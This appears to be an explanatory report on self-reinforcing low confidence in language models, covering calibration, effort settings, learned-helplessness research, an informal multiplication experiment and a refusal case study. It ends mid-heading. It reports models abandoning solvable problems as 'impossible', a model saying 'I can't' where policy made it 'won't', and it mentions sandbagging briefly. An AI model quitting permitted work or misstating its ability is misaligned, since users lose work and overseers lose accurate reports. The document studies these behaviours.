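# Self-reinforcing low confidence in AI models, and how evaluations separate effort from capability

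## What confidence, effort and capability mean for a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes stop working on a problem before they have solved it. Suppose a tester gives a model ten multiplication problems of increasing size and asks it to work them out by hand. The model gets the first four right, writes that the other six are "impossible", and stops. Its score of four out of ten doesn't show whether it was unable to solve the other six or could have solved them but quit because success looked unlikely. In the second case, the low expectation helped cause the failure that seems to justify it. If the failure then keeps the expectation low or lowers it further, the low confidence is self-reinforcing.

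In this report, "expects" and "tries" describe behaviour and do not imply that the model experiences anything. A model expects to fail if it states a low probability of success, or if its conduct or internal activity implies one. It tries hard if it does a lot of work. Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, writes about what models believe about themselves, but says in a footnote that he does not mean belief in the human sense.

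### Obtaining a model's confidence

Confidence is the probability of success on a given task that a model states, or that its behaviour or internal activity implies. The simplest way to get a number is to ask the model, but what the number means depends on when one asks. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to report confidence, separates confidence before an attempt from confidence after it. Before an attempt, the model has only the question x, so its confidence estimates P(correct | x), the share of attempts at that question that would succeed. Afterwards, it also has its working z and its answer ŷ, so its confidence estimates P(correct | x, z, ŷ), the chance that this particular answer is right. A model may reasonably start at 30% on a hard problem, find a method that holds up when checked, and finish at 95%. The earlier estimate matters more for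 the self-reinforcing loop, because a judgement on a finished answer comes too late to affect the work behind it, unless the model then tries again.

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking for it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives one estimate. Another comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a standard probe that estimates the probability of a correct answer as σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activity values at one layer of the network, w and b are weights fitted on questions with known results, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Probes require access to a model's internals,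 which companies rarely give to outsiders, so outside testers often have only the confidence the model states in its text.

These methods can give very different confidence readings for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of answers from five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer and its grade fixed and changed only the text before the answer. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The first reading was lower than the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, and the second was higher in all 20. A claim that a model is underconfident therefore means little unless we know how the researchers measured its confidence.

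*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites findings that, without special training, the confidence numbers models state bunch at a few points of the scale and separate right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do. The stated numbers still carry some information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind. They took the model's internal activity just after its answer to a low-confidence question and copied it into the same position for a high-confidence question. The stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer had not changed. The activity at that position also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. But intervening just before the answer began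 had no effect, so the activity they found seems to reflect a judgement of the finished answer and is not evidence of an expectation that could govern effort.

A model's internal activity can predict its success before it starts writing. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on this early activity. On mathematics and coding tasks, the probes predicted success better than the length or wording of the question did. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses this information to set how much work it does.

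### Calibration and the Brier score

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate. If a model gives itself a 70% chance of solving each of ten tasks and solves seven, it is calibrated on them. If it solves nine, it is underconfident, and if it solves four, it is overconfident.

Calibration alone is a weak test. As Finlay and colleagues point out, a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every task, which tells nobody which answers to distrust. The Brier score is more demanding. It is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome,

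Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where n is the number of tasks, pᵢ is the probability stated for task i, and cᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. The model that says 70% ten times and solves seven tasks scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21. A model that says 90% on the seven it solves and 20% on the three it fails scores (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.019, because its numbers also tell the two groups apart.

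Neither measure accounts for how hard the model worked. Suppose the model in the multiplication example gave itself a 5% chance on each of the six large products and then quit all six. Its Brier score on them would be 0.05², or 0.0025, which is close to perfect. If it would have solved five of the six with full effort, the same forecasts would score about 0.75 against those outcomes, three times worse than saying 50% every time.

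We therefore have to specify which success rate the confidence is meant to match. The observed success rate is the share of tasks a model solves at whatever effort it makes. The full-effort success rate is the share it would solve if it worked on each task as well as it can, which is the working definition of capability here. The multiplying model is nearly calibrated against its observed rate but severely underconfident against its full-effort rate. Ordinary calibration tests use the observed rate. Finlay and colleagues state that their target for confidence before an attempt is the model's success as it currently behaves, not the inherent difficulty of the question, so the target reflects any habit of giving up on some kind of problem.

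### Thinking tokens and effort settings

Effort is the work a model puts into a task. In most current systems, much of that work is writing text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and the tokens in those steps are its thinking tokens. If the model can use tools, effort also includes the searches it runs, the files it opens, the checks it makes, and whether it keeps working to the end.

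Many developers now offer a setting that controls effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4.5, describes an "effort" parameter that applies to all tokens, whether they are used for thinking, tool calls or the reply to the user. It adds that the number of tokens the model uses depends on the problem's difficulty and on the model's "prior" about how many it will need. By Anthropic's account, then, effort depends partly on how much work the model expects a problem to take. Low effort need not mean that the model expects to fail, because it may do little work when it is confident that the problem is easy.

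Anthropic's current developer page, *Effort*, lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. It calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a model at low effort still thinks about a sufficiently hard problem, but less than it would at a higher level. Models also make fewer tool calls at lower levels. When working under long instructions at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* describes effort as also including how far the model goes in a multi-step task before it checks in with the user. A tester who sees a model stop early should therefore check the effort setting before concluding anything about confidence.

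The same effort level can also produce different amounts of thinking in different models, as it does in Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5 runs at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so a tester who moves from the older model to the newer one without setting the effort level changes both the model and the effort.

It would be convenient to count thinking tokens and call the total effort, and many studies do roughly that. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, who use the count themselves, call it "a coarse proxy". There are several reasons for caution:

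- Work can move out of the thinking text. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, looked at tasks that a model solved at every setting. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls per task on average, against 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. A count of thinking tokens would have put the more laborious runs at zero.
- Length may reflect familiarity. In maze problems, *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the length of the thinking text tracked the difficulty of a maze only when the maze resembled those in the training data.
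- Tokens are unequal. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes counting the share of tokens for which the network's prediction keeps changing until its deeper layers. That share correlated strongly with accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science problems.

An effort setting may hardly change how much work a model does, so it can't replace measuring that work. On simple arithmetic, Hu and Wang found that two open OpenAI models wrote about as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low. They interpret the setting as an upper limit that easy problems never reach. Sun and colleagues found that costs rose with the setting even on tasks already solved at low effort, and they compare the setting to a fixed multiplier. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both descriptions may be right where they apply. Evaluators need to record the setting along with the tokens the model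 used, its tool calls and checks, and where it stopped.

### Why one score cannot separate effort from capability

An observed score depends on what a model can do and on how much it did. If a model fails every task that it abandons, then

observed success rate = share of tasks worked through × success rate on those tasks.

A score of four out of ten fits a model that works through all ten tasks and solves four. It fits one that works through eight and solves half of them, and one that works through four, solves them all and quits the rest. If working a task through counts as full effort, the model that tried everything has a full-effort rate of about 40%. For the model that quit six tasks, the score allows any full-effort rate from 40% to 100%. Early quitting, which means ending a task with work undone while budget remains, leaves the evaluator with no evidence on exactly the tasks in dispute.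 (Sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its capability, can produce the same score for a different reason.)

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models that finish their tasks. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. Equal scores at those settings would hide a difference in capability. A single model's score also varies with its reasoning setting, so it doesn't measure ability alone. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at 86.6%, 91.4% and 92.0% on mathematics at low, medium and high reasoning.

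A model's score at the highest effort setting is only an estimate of its full-effort rate, the best it can do, so an evaluator has to test that setting against others. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, Sun and colleagues saw GPT-5.6-sol solve 76 at high effort and 73 at the next level up. They ran each task once per level, so the drop may be due to chance.

### Three causal links and three views

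For low confidence to sustain itself, three things have to be true of the same model:

1. Confidence to effort: a lower expectation of success makes the model do less. It is not enough that the two fall together, because a hard task could lower both.
2. Effort to outcome: the missing work costs successes that the model would otherwise have had. The GPT-OSS-20B figures bear on this link and on neither of the others.
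3. Outcome to confidence: the failure keeps confidence low or lowers it further, whether within one conversation or through later training.

If any one of them fails, there is no loop, though a model may still be underconfident, or lazy, or simply weak.

People who have looked at models giving up draw three different conclusions. One, held by Goedecke, is that models often fail at tasks they could do because they underestimate their abilities, and that encouragement or better training would help them succeed. Another is that overconfidence is the larger problem, because models claim successes they haven't achieved far more often than they give up on tasks they could do, and that raising their confidence would make this worse. The third is that falling effort is a sign of a real limit, and that models do less on the hardest problems because they have no working method left to apply, so more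 effort wouldn't help.

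## How low confidence can confirm itself

In Goedecke's view, AI models fail at tasks they could do because they underestimate themselves. One objection is that an able model that expects to fail should learn from its results that it is wrong. But a simple model of repeated choice, in which the agent could be a person, an animal or a program, shows how that correction can fail to happen. Only tests on language models can settle whether they behave this way.

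### A worked example

An agent meets the same kind of task over and over. Success pays 1 and failure pays nothing. Full effort costs 0.3 and in fact succeeds 80% of the time. Low effort costs nothing and succeeds 10% of the time. The agent has the right figure for low effort but has to estimate the full-effort success rate, and p is its estimate. It expects to gain p − 0.3 from full effort and 0.1 from low effort, so it makes a full effort only if

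p − 0.3 > 0.1, or p > 0.4.

An agent that knew the true rate would always make a full effort, because its average payoff would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 per task. An agent that sticks to low effort averages 0.4 less per task.

A Beta distribution is the standard way to describe a belief about an unknown success rate. An agent with a Beta(*a*, *b*) belief acts as though it had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. Its estimate *p* is the mean, *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each new result adds 1 to *a* or *b*. An agent that starts at Beta(3, 7) has a *p* of 0.30. Because this is below 0.4, it makes a low effort and typically succeeds on one of the next ten tasks.

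If the agent treats those ten results as results of full effort, its belief moves to Beta(4, 16) and p falls to 0.20. The failures produced by its own low effort now make effort look even less worthwhile. With more tasks, p drifts towards the low-effort rate of 0.10. After a hundred tasks with ten successes, it is 13/110, or about 0.12. If the agent instead accounts for its low effort when it interprets the ten results, it learns nothing about full effort from them. Its belief stays at Beta(3, 7), so it makes a low effort on every later task too.

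The loop therefore persists only if the agent has no data from full-effort attempts or fails to account for how hard it tried. An agent that sometimes made a full effort, and kept track of when it did, would discover that its confidence was too low.

Now suppose someone requires the agent to make ten full-effort attempts, and eight succeed. The table shows the result for two starting points, along with the cases above and an agent that starts out more confident.

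| Starting belief | Ten tasks | Belief afterwards | p | Next free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 7) | Low effort, 1 success, read as full effort | Beta(4, 16) | 0.20 | Low effort |
| Beta(3, 7) | Low effort, 1 success, effort allowed for | Beta(3, 7) | 0.30 | Low effort |
| Beta(3, 7) | Required full effort, 8 successes | Beta(11, 9) | 0.55 | Full effort |
| Beta(4, 16) | Required full effort, 8 successes | Beta(12, 18) | 0.40 | Low effort |
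| Beta(5, 5) | Full effort by choice, 8 successes | Beta(13, 7) | 0.65 | Full effort |

Ten required attempts raise the estimate of the agent that starts at Beta(3, 7) above 0.40, which is enough to break the cycle. The agent at Beta(4, 16) only reaches 0.40, so it does not quite escape. The longer an agent has misread its results, the more full-effort attempts it needs to correct its estimate. After a hundred misread tasks, it would need about 78 at an 80% success rate.

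The agent that starts at Beta(5, 5) needs no help, because it tries and soon learns that trying works. But if its first three attempts all fail, which happens 0.8% of the time, p drops to 5/13, or 0.38, and it stops trying. The misreading agent can also recover by luck. Two successes in its first two low-effort attempts would raise p to 5/12, just past the threshold, but the chance of that is 1%.

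### Why calibration tests miss the loop

An ordinary calibration test can't detect the loop because it compares stated confidence with the observed success rate. The misreading agent ends up stating 10% confidence and succeeding 10% of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated even though it would succeed 80% of the time with full effort.

The test is even more misleading while the loop is under way. At Beta(4, 16), the agent states 20% confidence and succeeds 10% of the time, so it appears overconfident on the test even though its stated confidence is 60 points below its full-effort success rate. Training the agent to match its observed results would lower its confidence to 10%, further from what it can do.

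An agent that takes its own effort into account can avoid overconfidence and still be stuck in low confidence. For example, it might correctly give itself a 10% chance of succeeding at the next task because it knows it will make little effort, but estimate its chance with full effort at 30% when the true chance is 80%. A tester can check the second estimate only by getting the agent to make a full effort, not by asking more questions or wording them better.

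### Learned helplessness and self-efficacy

Psychologists came across something like this loop in the 1960s. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes how two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs 64 trials in which a shock followed a tone. When the dogs were later shocked in a different box, they failed to learn to escape by jumping a low hurdle, which untreated dogs learned easily.

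In 1967 Seligman and Maier tested whether the shocks themselves or the lack of control over them had caused this. Dogs in one group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first, but its actions had no effect on them. A third group received no shocks. Only the dogs without control later failed to learn to escape.

The two psychologists proposed that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference, a state they called "learned helplessness". In their account, an animal has control when the probability of an outcome if it acts differs from the probability if it doesn't. In the worked example, those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, a difference of 0.7. The agent at Beta(3, 7) believes the difference is 0.2, less than the 0.3 needed to justify the effort. A helpless dog, in the original theory, had learned that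 the difference was zero. The theory explains how outcomes affect confidence, which is a step the loop requires.

Maier and Seligman, who proposed the theory of learned helplessness, wrote in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016) that the original theory "got it backwards". They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged aversive events, and that animals learn when they have control. Baratta and colleagues describe the experiments behind this revision. When researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could end shocks by turning a wheel, the rats still learned to turn it, but later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. When researchers activated the same region in rats without control, those rats later escaped well.

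The revision weakens the analogy with self-confirming low confidence. If passivity is the default, an animal can be passive without having concluded anything from its failures. The effect also lasts only two or three days, and Baratta and colleagues trace its end to the recovery of receptors in the brainstem. There is no reason to expect a belief that persists for lack of new evidence to fade in that time.

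The experiments are better evidence about how to prevent the problem. Animals that first had control over shocks did not become passive after later inescapable shocks, and in one study the protection was still present 56 days later. Dogs with early experience of control also pressed the panel more than untreated dogs did after pressing had stopped working. In the worked example, starting at Beta(5, 5) has a similar effect. However, female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did but gained no protection from it.

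*The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021) found a comparable pattern in an experiment with people. Participants tried less often to avoid an unpleasant sound as uncontrollable trials went on, then tried more often again in a new setting where they had control. Boredom could explain some of the decline, but it would less easily explain the recovery.

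Self-efficacy, a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura, is a person's belief in their own capacity to succeed. *The Process of Self-Discovery* (Lemoine, 2016), an economics paper, summarises findings by Bandura and others that people with stronger self-efficacy choose to work harder and persist longer after setbacks. The belief appears to improve performance through this extra effort rather than directly.

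### Models of low-effort traps

Lemoine builds these findings into a mathematical model. The agent doesn't know its own talent, and effort achieves more the more talented it is. After a run of poor results, it lowers its estimate of its talent and reduces its effort. If the estimate falls far enough, no effort seems worthwhile, and the agent stops trying. It then receives no more information about its talent, so it can't correct the estimate. The agent reasons correctly from each result, and its only mistake is ignoring how its current effort affects what it will know and be able to do later.

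Agents that are less certain of their estimated chance of success fall into this trap more easily, even if their average estimate is the same. In the Beta model, agents at Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both put their chance of success at 50%. After two failures, the first agent's estimate drops to 0.33 and it stops trying, while the second's drops only to 0.48 and it carries on. Uncertainty also makes recovery easier. If agents at Beta(3, 7) and Beta(30, 70) are required to make ten attempts and succeed at eight, the first agent's estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.55, while the second's rises from 0.30 to only 0.35.

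In Lemoine's model, talent can grow with effort and decay without it, so an agent that stops trying may become as weak as it believed it was. In the worked example, the full-effort rate stays at 80%, and requiring a few attempts would reveal it. If lack of practice lowers that rate, those attempts will reveal a real weakness that low confidence helped create.

Dalton, Ghosal and Turchet (2026), in *Disadvantage and Beliefs*, study people who have the same ability but face different circumstances. A person tries only if p, their believed chance of success, is at least c/v, where c is the cost of effort and v is the value of success. Disadvantage lowers v and so raises this threshold. Each success moves p halfway to 1, each failure moves it halfway to 0, and p doesn't change if the person doesn't try. The paper defines a "pessimistic low-effort trap" as a state in which p is below the threshold,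 the true success rate is above it, and the person has stopped trying.

According to the paper, low effort is the only state an agent can never leave when success is possible but not certain and the threshold lies between 0 and 1. Under the paper's updating rule, with the numbers from the worked example, two failures in a row always take p to 0.25 or below, under the 0.4 threshold. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will fail twice in a row within 30 attempts on average, and then stay at low effort permanently. This outcome is certain because the rule quickly discounts older results. Under the Beta rule, an agent with many past successes hardly reacts to a failure, and one that starts at Beta(5, 5) will most likely never stop trying.

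A larger reward for success can also get the agent to try, without changing its confidence. In the worked example, if the reward is R instead of 1, the threshold becomes 0.1 + 0.3/R. Tripling the reward lowers the threshold to 0.2, and the agent at Beta(3, 7) starts trying at once. A low expectation of success reduces effort only when the reward is too small to justify the effort.

Dalton and colleagues show that even farsighted agents can stay in the trap if they start out too pessimistic, and a calculation with the numbers above gives the same result. By its own estimate, the agent at Beta(3, 7) loses 0.1 each time it makes a full effort, so it would expect to lose 1 on a trial run of ten attempts made just to learn from them. It would need at least six successes to change its mind, and it puts the chance of that at about 11%. Weighting the possible gains by their probabilities, it expects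 the trial run to be worthwhile only if more than about a hundred similar tasks will follow. For a shorter series, refusing to experiment is sensible given what it believes, even though it is able to succeed.

Outside help can also keep people trying at something they cannot do. In one version of the model, Dalton and colleagues add a role model whose success counts as an extra success in every period. The person's belief then never falls below one half, so anyone whose bar is lower than that keeps trying, even if their efforts never succeed. They therefore recommend such help only where the true success rate exceeds the bar, which the helper has to know and the person does not.

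### Why underconfidence can outlast overconfidence

An overconfident agent can correct itself by trying and failing. Suppose its true full-effort success rate is only 20%, but it starts at Beta(6, 4), where p is 0.60. It makes a full effort on ten tasks, succeeds twice, and moves to Beta(8, 12), where p is 0.40 and it stops making a full effort. It has lost 0.2 per task for ten tasks. The underconfident agent at Beta(3, 7) loses 0.4 per task for as long as tasks keep coming, because it never makes the full-effort attempts that would correct its estimate.

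Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, shows that the difference persists even when an underconfident agent never stops trying altogether. The agent's reward is

reward = effort × ability + noise.

Dividing the result by effort gives an estimate of ability with an error of noise ÷ effort. If the noise doesn't depend on effort, doubling the effort halves the typical error, so the estimate should get four times the weight. The agent works harder when it thinks it is more able, so a confident agent gets more precise evidence about its ability than a doubtful one.

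Suppose two agents each have a true ability of 1, put in effort equal to their estimated ability, and give their current belief as much weight as one result obtained at effort 1. Good luck has raised one agent's estimate to 1.5, and equally bad luck has lowered the other's to 0.5. After one more result of average luck, the overconfident agent's estimate falls to 1.15, while the underconfident agent's rises only to 0.60. Their average estimate was 1 before this result and is now 0.88, even though neither agent has reasoned badly. In the full model, agents that start with correct estimates become underconfident on average and approach the truth only as data accumulate without limit.

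The result reverses if the agent believes that greater effort makes outcomes much noisier. Lemoine gives the example of a runner who thinks that running harder makes small changes in weather, fitness or diet matter more. This runner dismisses a bad race after a hard effort as bad luck, and learns most when holding back. In the earlier numerical example, if the noise variance rises with the fourth power of effort, the overconfident agent's estimate falls only to 1.35, while the underconfident agent's recovers to 0.90. If noise comes entirely from temporary changes in ability, overconfidence and underconfidence fade at the same rate.

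Other economists have described further ways overconfidence can last. In several papers that Lemoine cites, people stop gathering information once they have had good enough news, so those who become highly confident stay that way. In a 2016 paper by Hestermann and Yaouanq, an overconfident agent credits its successes to its own ability and blames its failures on a harsh environment. In a 2017 paper, as Lemoine describes it, Heidhues and colleagues study an overconfident agent that never considers that it might be overconfident. They examine when its own choices lead to results that give it no reason to doubt itself.

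Underconfidence and overconfidence can each last if acting on them produces no clear evidence against them. An agent can stay underconfident because it never tries, or overconfident because it never checks its answers, so underconfidence is not always the more persistent error.

### Whether the human evidence is causal

These models prove that a loop can exist. Showing that people are in one would require evidence that changing someone's confidence changes their effort and results, but many studies only observe that confidence and success go together.

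In *Childhood confidence, schooling, and the labor market*, Page and Ruebeck (2022) followed 2,985 American children for up to 22 years. They counted children as underconfident in mathematics if they scored well on a test but said they were bad at the subject, and as overconfident if they scored poorly but said they were good at it. Compared with children who had similar scores, overconfident children did better on tests five years later and were more likely to finish high school, while underconfident children did worse on the later tests and were less likely to graduate from college. These associations held when Page and Ruebeck accounted for family background, general confidence, and the expectations of parents and teachers.

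The study does not claim that confidence caused these differences, and children may know something about their ability that the test missed. Like ordinary calibration tests, the study can also overlook underconfidence that lowers a child's score. A capable child who expected to fail, made little effort and scored poorly would count as having an accurate view of their ability rather than as underconfident.

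Some evidence comes closer to showing cause. Page and Ruebeck describe a 2017 study by Diamond and Persson of students aged 14 to 16 who received higher marks than they had earned. These students later had higher test scores, graduation rates and earnings. The gains extended to other subjects. Diamond and Persson take this as a sign that the marks had raised the students' belief in themselves, but they did not measure that belief. Dalton and colleagues report that when an intervention strengthened teachers' belief that their effort could influence students' results, the teachers worked harder for a lasting period and their students did better. This bears on the steps from confidence to effort and from effort to outcome. Dalton and colleagues also cite visits by successful local adults to villages in Madagascar, after which school attendance and test scores rose. But the visits changed beliefs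 about what education pays, so they may have raised the value of success without changing anyone's confidence.

The most direct experiment on confidence found no benefit. A well-known 2007 study had reported that highly overconfident children improved more over a memory task. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children’s Learning?*, repeated it with 30 children aged six to eight and found the same pattern, then showed that it was a statistical artefact. The 2007 study had measured overconfidence as the number of words a child predicted they would remember minus the number they remembered. Children who happened to do badly on the first list therefore tended to count as overconfident, and also to improve afterwards, because unusually low scores are usually followed by more typical ones. The same pattern appeared in simulated children whose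 confidence had no effect on their learning.

The researchers then changed confidence directly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All*, 64 children wore a device they believed could assess their memory. The researchers told a random half that their memory was excellent and the other half that it was poor. The false reports changed the children's confidence but did not affect how their recall changed over the task.

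This is good evidence that raising confidence need not raise performance, at least in a short memory task, but it is weaker evidence against the loop. Children of this age mostly overestimate their recall, so Hu, Zhao and colleagues were largely comparing more overconfidence with less. We would expect no difference in the worked example either, because an agent that puts its chances at 60% and one that puts them at 90% are both above the threshold, so they make the same effort.

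## The view that models fail at tasks they could do because they expect to fail

Goedecke argues that language models, unlike the children in the memory experiment, may often have too little confidence to try. A model learns what language models can do partly from text about earlier, weaker systems, so it may underestimate its own ability, especially at skills that only recent models have. Developers also train models not to claim more than they know. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, suggests that this could keep them from stating conclusions they have good grounds for. Models also seem to act on their estimates of their own ability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, although those estimates were too high. If the estimates were too low,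 the same behaviour would lead a model to turn down work it could do.

### The multiplication experiment

An independent researcher described the full self-reinforcing loop for language models in a 2026 online post about an informal experiment. The researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 twelve multiplication problems, from two three-digit numbers up to two fourteen-digit numbers, to solve without code or a calculator. In the plain prompt, the researcher asked the model to state its confidence on each problem and then give the answers one by one.

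Claude gave itself 92%, 75%, 40% and 15% on the four smallest problems and solved them all. It gave itself 3% on the seven-digit problem and less than 0.5% on the larger ones, and it gave up on all eight, calling the task impossible. The researcher then tried additions to the prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Correct out of 12 | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 92% on the smallest, under 0.5% on the largest |
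| "Don't doubt yourself" | 4 | Not given |
| Another copy of the model got all 12 right | 6 | 35% |
| Check every step | 7 to 9 | 35% |
| Check every step; another copy got all 12 | 10 | 40% |
| The same, with full effort on each problem | 11 | 45% |
| Attempt every problem | 12 | Under 1% on the hardest |
| Solve each problem by two methods that must agree | 12 | Under 1% on the hardest |

When the prompt required full effort and matching answers from two methods, Claude solved all twelve problems in each of four runs, but its stated confidence on the six largest problems stayed below 1%. The researcher prints one of the fourteen-digit products, which is correct.

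Claude's forecasts for the eight problems it abandoned have a nearly perfect Brier score of about 0.0001. The same forecasts would score about 0.98, close to the worst possible, against the results Claude got when it had to finish the problems.

The researcher also found that confidence depended on whether the model expected to do the work. Claude put its chance of solving a nine-digit multiplication at 0.1% when it was only asked for an estimate, and at 15% to 25% when it was also told to prove its answer. The researcher suggests several explanations, including that the model thinks harder about an estimate that someone will check. Or the model may have been estimating its chance of producing the product straight away in the first case and its chance of getting there with written working in the second, so both estimates could be right.

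The researcher's other results make this jump hard to interpret. The plain prompt also told the model to solve each problem after stating its confidence, but with that prompt its stated confidence was below 0.5% on problems of about the same size. Small changes in wording may therefore explain much of the difference, as they did when Kim and Kang changed the text before a fixed answer.

### Which steps of the loop the experiment supports

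The experiment best supports the claim that effort affects the outcome. Claude failed eight problems when it could stop and solved them when it had to finish. Four runs per prompt are enough to support this claim, because chance cannot plausibly explain four perfect runs on problems with a true success rate below 1%, but they are too few to rank the milder prompts. The researcher also dropped one of the four runs as an outlier before averaging, and in a test of early quitting, the outlier may be the run in which the model kept going.

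It is less clear which kind of effort helped. In the table, the researcher credits all twelve successes to the instruction to attempt every problem, but elsewhere reports that this instruction raised the score only from 4 to 7 and that the second method, checking, raised it to 12. If the lower figure is right, checking helped more than attempting every problem. Separating the two effects would require runs that change one instruction at a time.

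The evidence that confidence controls effort is much weaker. Claude quit on the same problems where it stated low confidence, but the size of the numbers could have caused both. Telling it not to doubt itself made no difference to the score. Its score was higher, and apparently its confidence was too, when it was told that another copy had solved everything. But it could have worked harder because it learned that the task was possible, or because it had a standard to meet.

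Above all, the best scores came without confidence in the hardest problems. A model that put its chances below 1% still did pages of arithmetic correctly when the prompt required it. Low confidence therefore did not prevent effort. It may still explain why Claude stopped when it had a choice, as it does for the agent in the worked example. To show that, the researcher would have had to change confidence alone and then measure how much work the model did. (The stated confidence of 45% in one row and under 1% in the next need not mean that confidence fell. The higher figure may be an average over all twelve problems, and the lower one covers only the hardest.)

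The experiment can't show whether failure lowers later confidence, or whether solving the large problems would have made Claude more confident about the next set. Claude gave its confidence before it started, and each run began in a new chat with no record of earlier ones.

The researcher repeated the tests on OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and reports the same pattern, including confidence at least a thousand times too low on the fourteen-digit problem. But the lowest confidence reported for the plain prompt was 53% for GPT and 30% for Gemini, and a stated confidence of 53% can be too low by at most a factor of two. GPT also refused all ten problems with fifteen-digit numbers, while Claude, whose stated confidence went far lower, attempted them. If confidence governed effort the same way across models, we would expect the reverse.

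Both of the other models sometimes answered very large problems correctly and instantly without showing their working, and the researcher could not rule out that they had run code out of sight. The researcher ran all the tests in ordinary browser chats, where the companies' own instructions to the model may differ and the tester cannot control every setting. The researcher submitted two write-ups to a web forum, which rejected both under its rule against text that relies heavily on language models. The rejections concern the writing, not the arithmetic, but the results have not been independently replicated.

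The experiment also found tasks where more effort was not enough. Claude solved all ten of the fifteen-digit problems. It solved a thirty-digit problem once, with guidance on method, and a fifty-digit problem once, with suggested techniques. Because this help went beyond encouragement, those two successes do not show what the model would have done by working harder on its own. It tried a hundred-digit problem in earnest and failed.

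### Training that may teach a model to claim inability

A model might also learn to call itself incapable without ever failing at the task. In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) argues that this can happen through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. If answers on some subject earn low ratings, the model may learn to say that it cannot deal with that subject. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness in animals, and uses the term only to describe behaviour.

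The evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean between Lee and a commercial model that the paper does not name. Lee sorted the model's replies into normal work, claims of inability, and remarks about its own role. The model analysed the Korean market for AI hiring start-ups at length, weighing regulation, data and competitors. When Lee asked for critical judgements of the model's provider, it replied that it had no access to internal documents or no basis for a judgement. When pressed, it agreed that treating other companies differently was "an obvious inconsistency" from the outside.

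Lee takes the market analysis as evidence that the model had the ability it denied. But analysing a market is a different task from judging whether a company trains its product to push sales, and nobody graded an attempt at the second task, so there is no full-effort success rate to show whether the model understated its ability.

The paper also offers a formula for the tendency to refuse,

P(refusal) = σ(β(A − C)),

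before an adjustment for replies in which the model talks about its own role. Here A is the pressure from training and policy, C is competence, and β sets how sharply refusal responds to the difference. Lee describes C in one place as the model's perceived ability and in another as its actual capacity. The loop depends on a gap between exactly these two quantities, so a formula with one symbol for both can't represent it. Nor did Lee measure A or C. The analysis infers their difference from the labels on the replies, which makes the resulting curve a summary of the labels and not a test of the theory.

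A simpler reading is that the model was declining under a policy. A provider has legal and commercial reasons to train its model not to judge the provider, and a model trained that way could decline without expecting to fail. It may say "I can't" when "I won't" would be more accurate. Lee accepts that this explanation fits the evidence, but argues that learned incapacity also describes how the caution appears in claims of inability and in the stories the model tells about its role.

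One detail supports the view that the model refused because of a policy, not because it expected to fail. When Lee renamed the provider "company X" and the model "Model-Z", the model analysed its own pattern of refusals without objecting. Changing the names adds no ability and little information, but it could easily take a request outside a policy. If so, encouraging the model would be the wrong remedy.

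Claims of inability became more common later in the conversation. Earlier refusals may have led to later ones, but so may Lee's questions about the provider, which also accumulated. Lee had also chosen the material because it contained such refusals, and kept pointing out contradictions to provoke them. The paper describes itself as an exploratory case study and makes no claim about how common the behaviour is or what causes it.

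### Forecasts that retreat from their own reasoning

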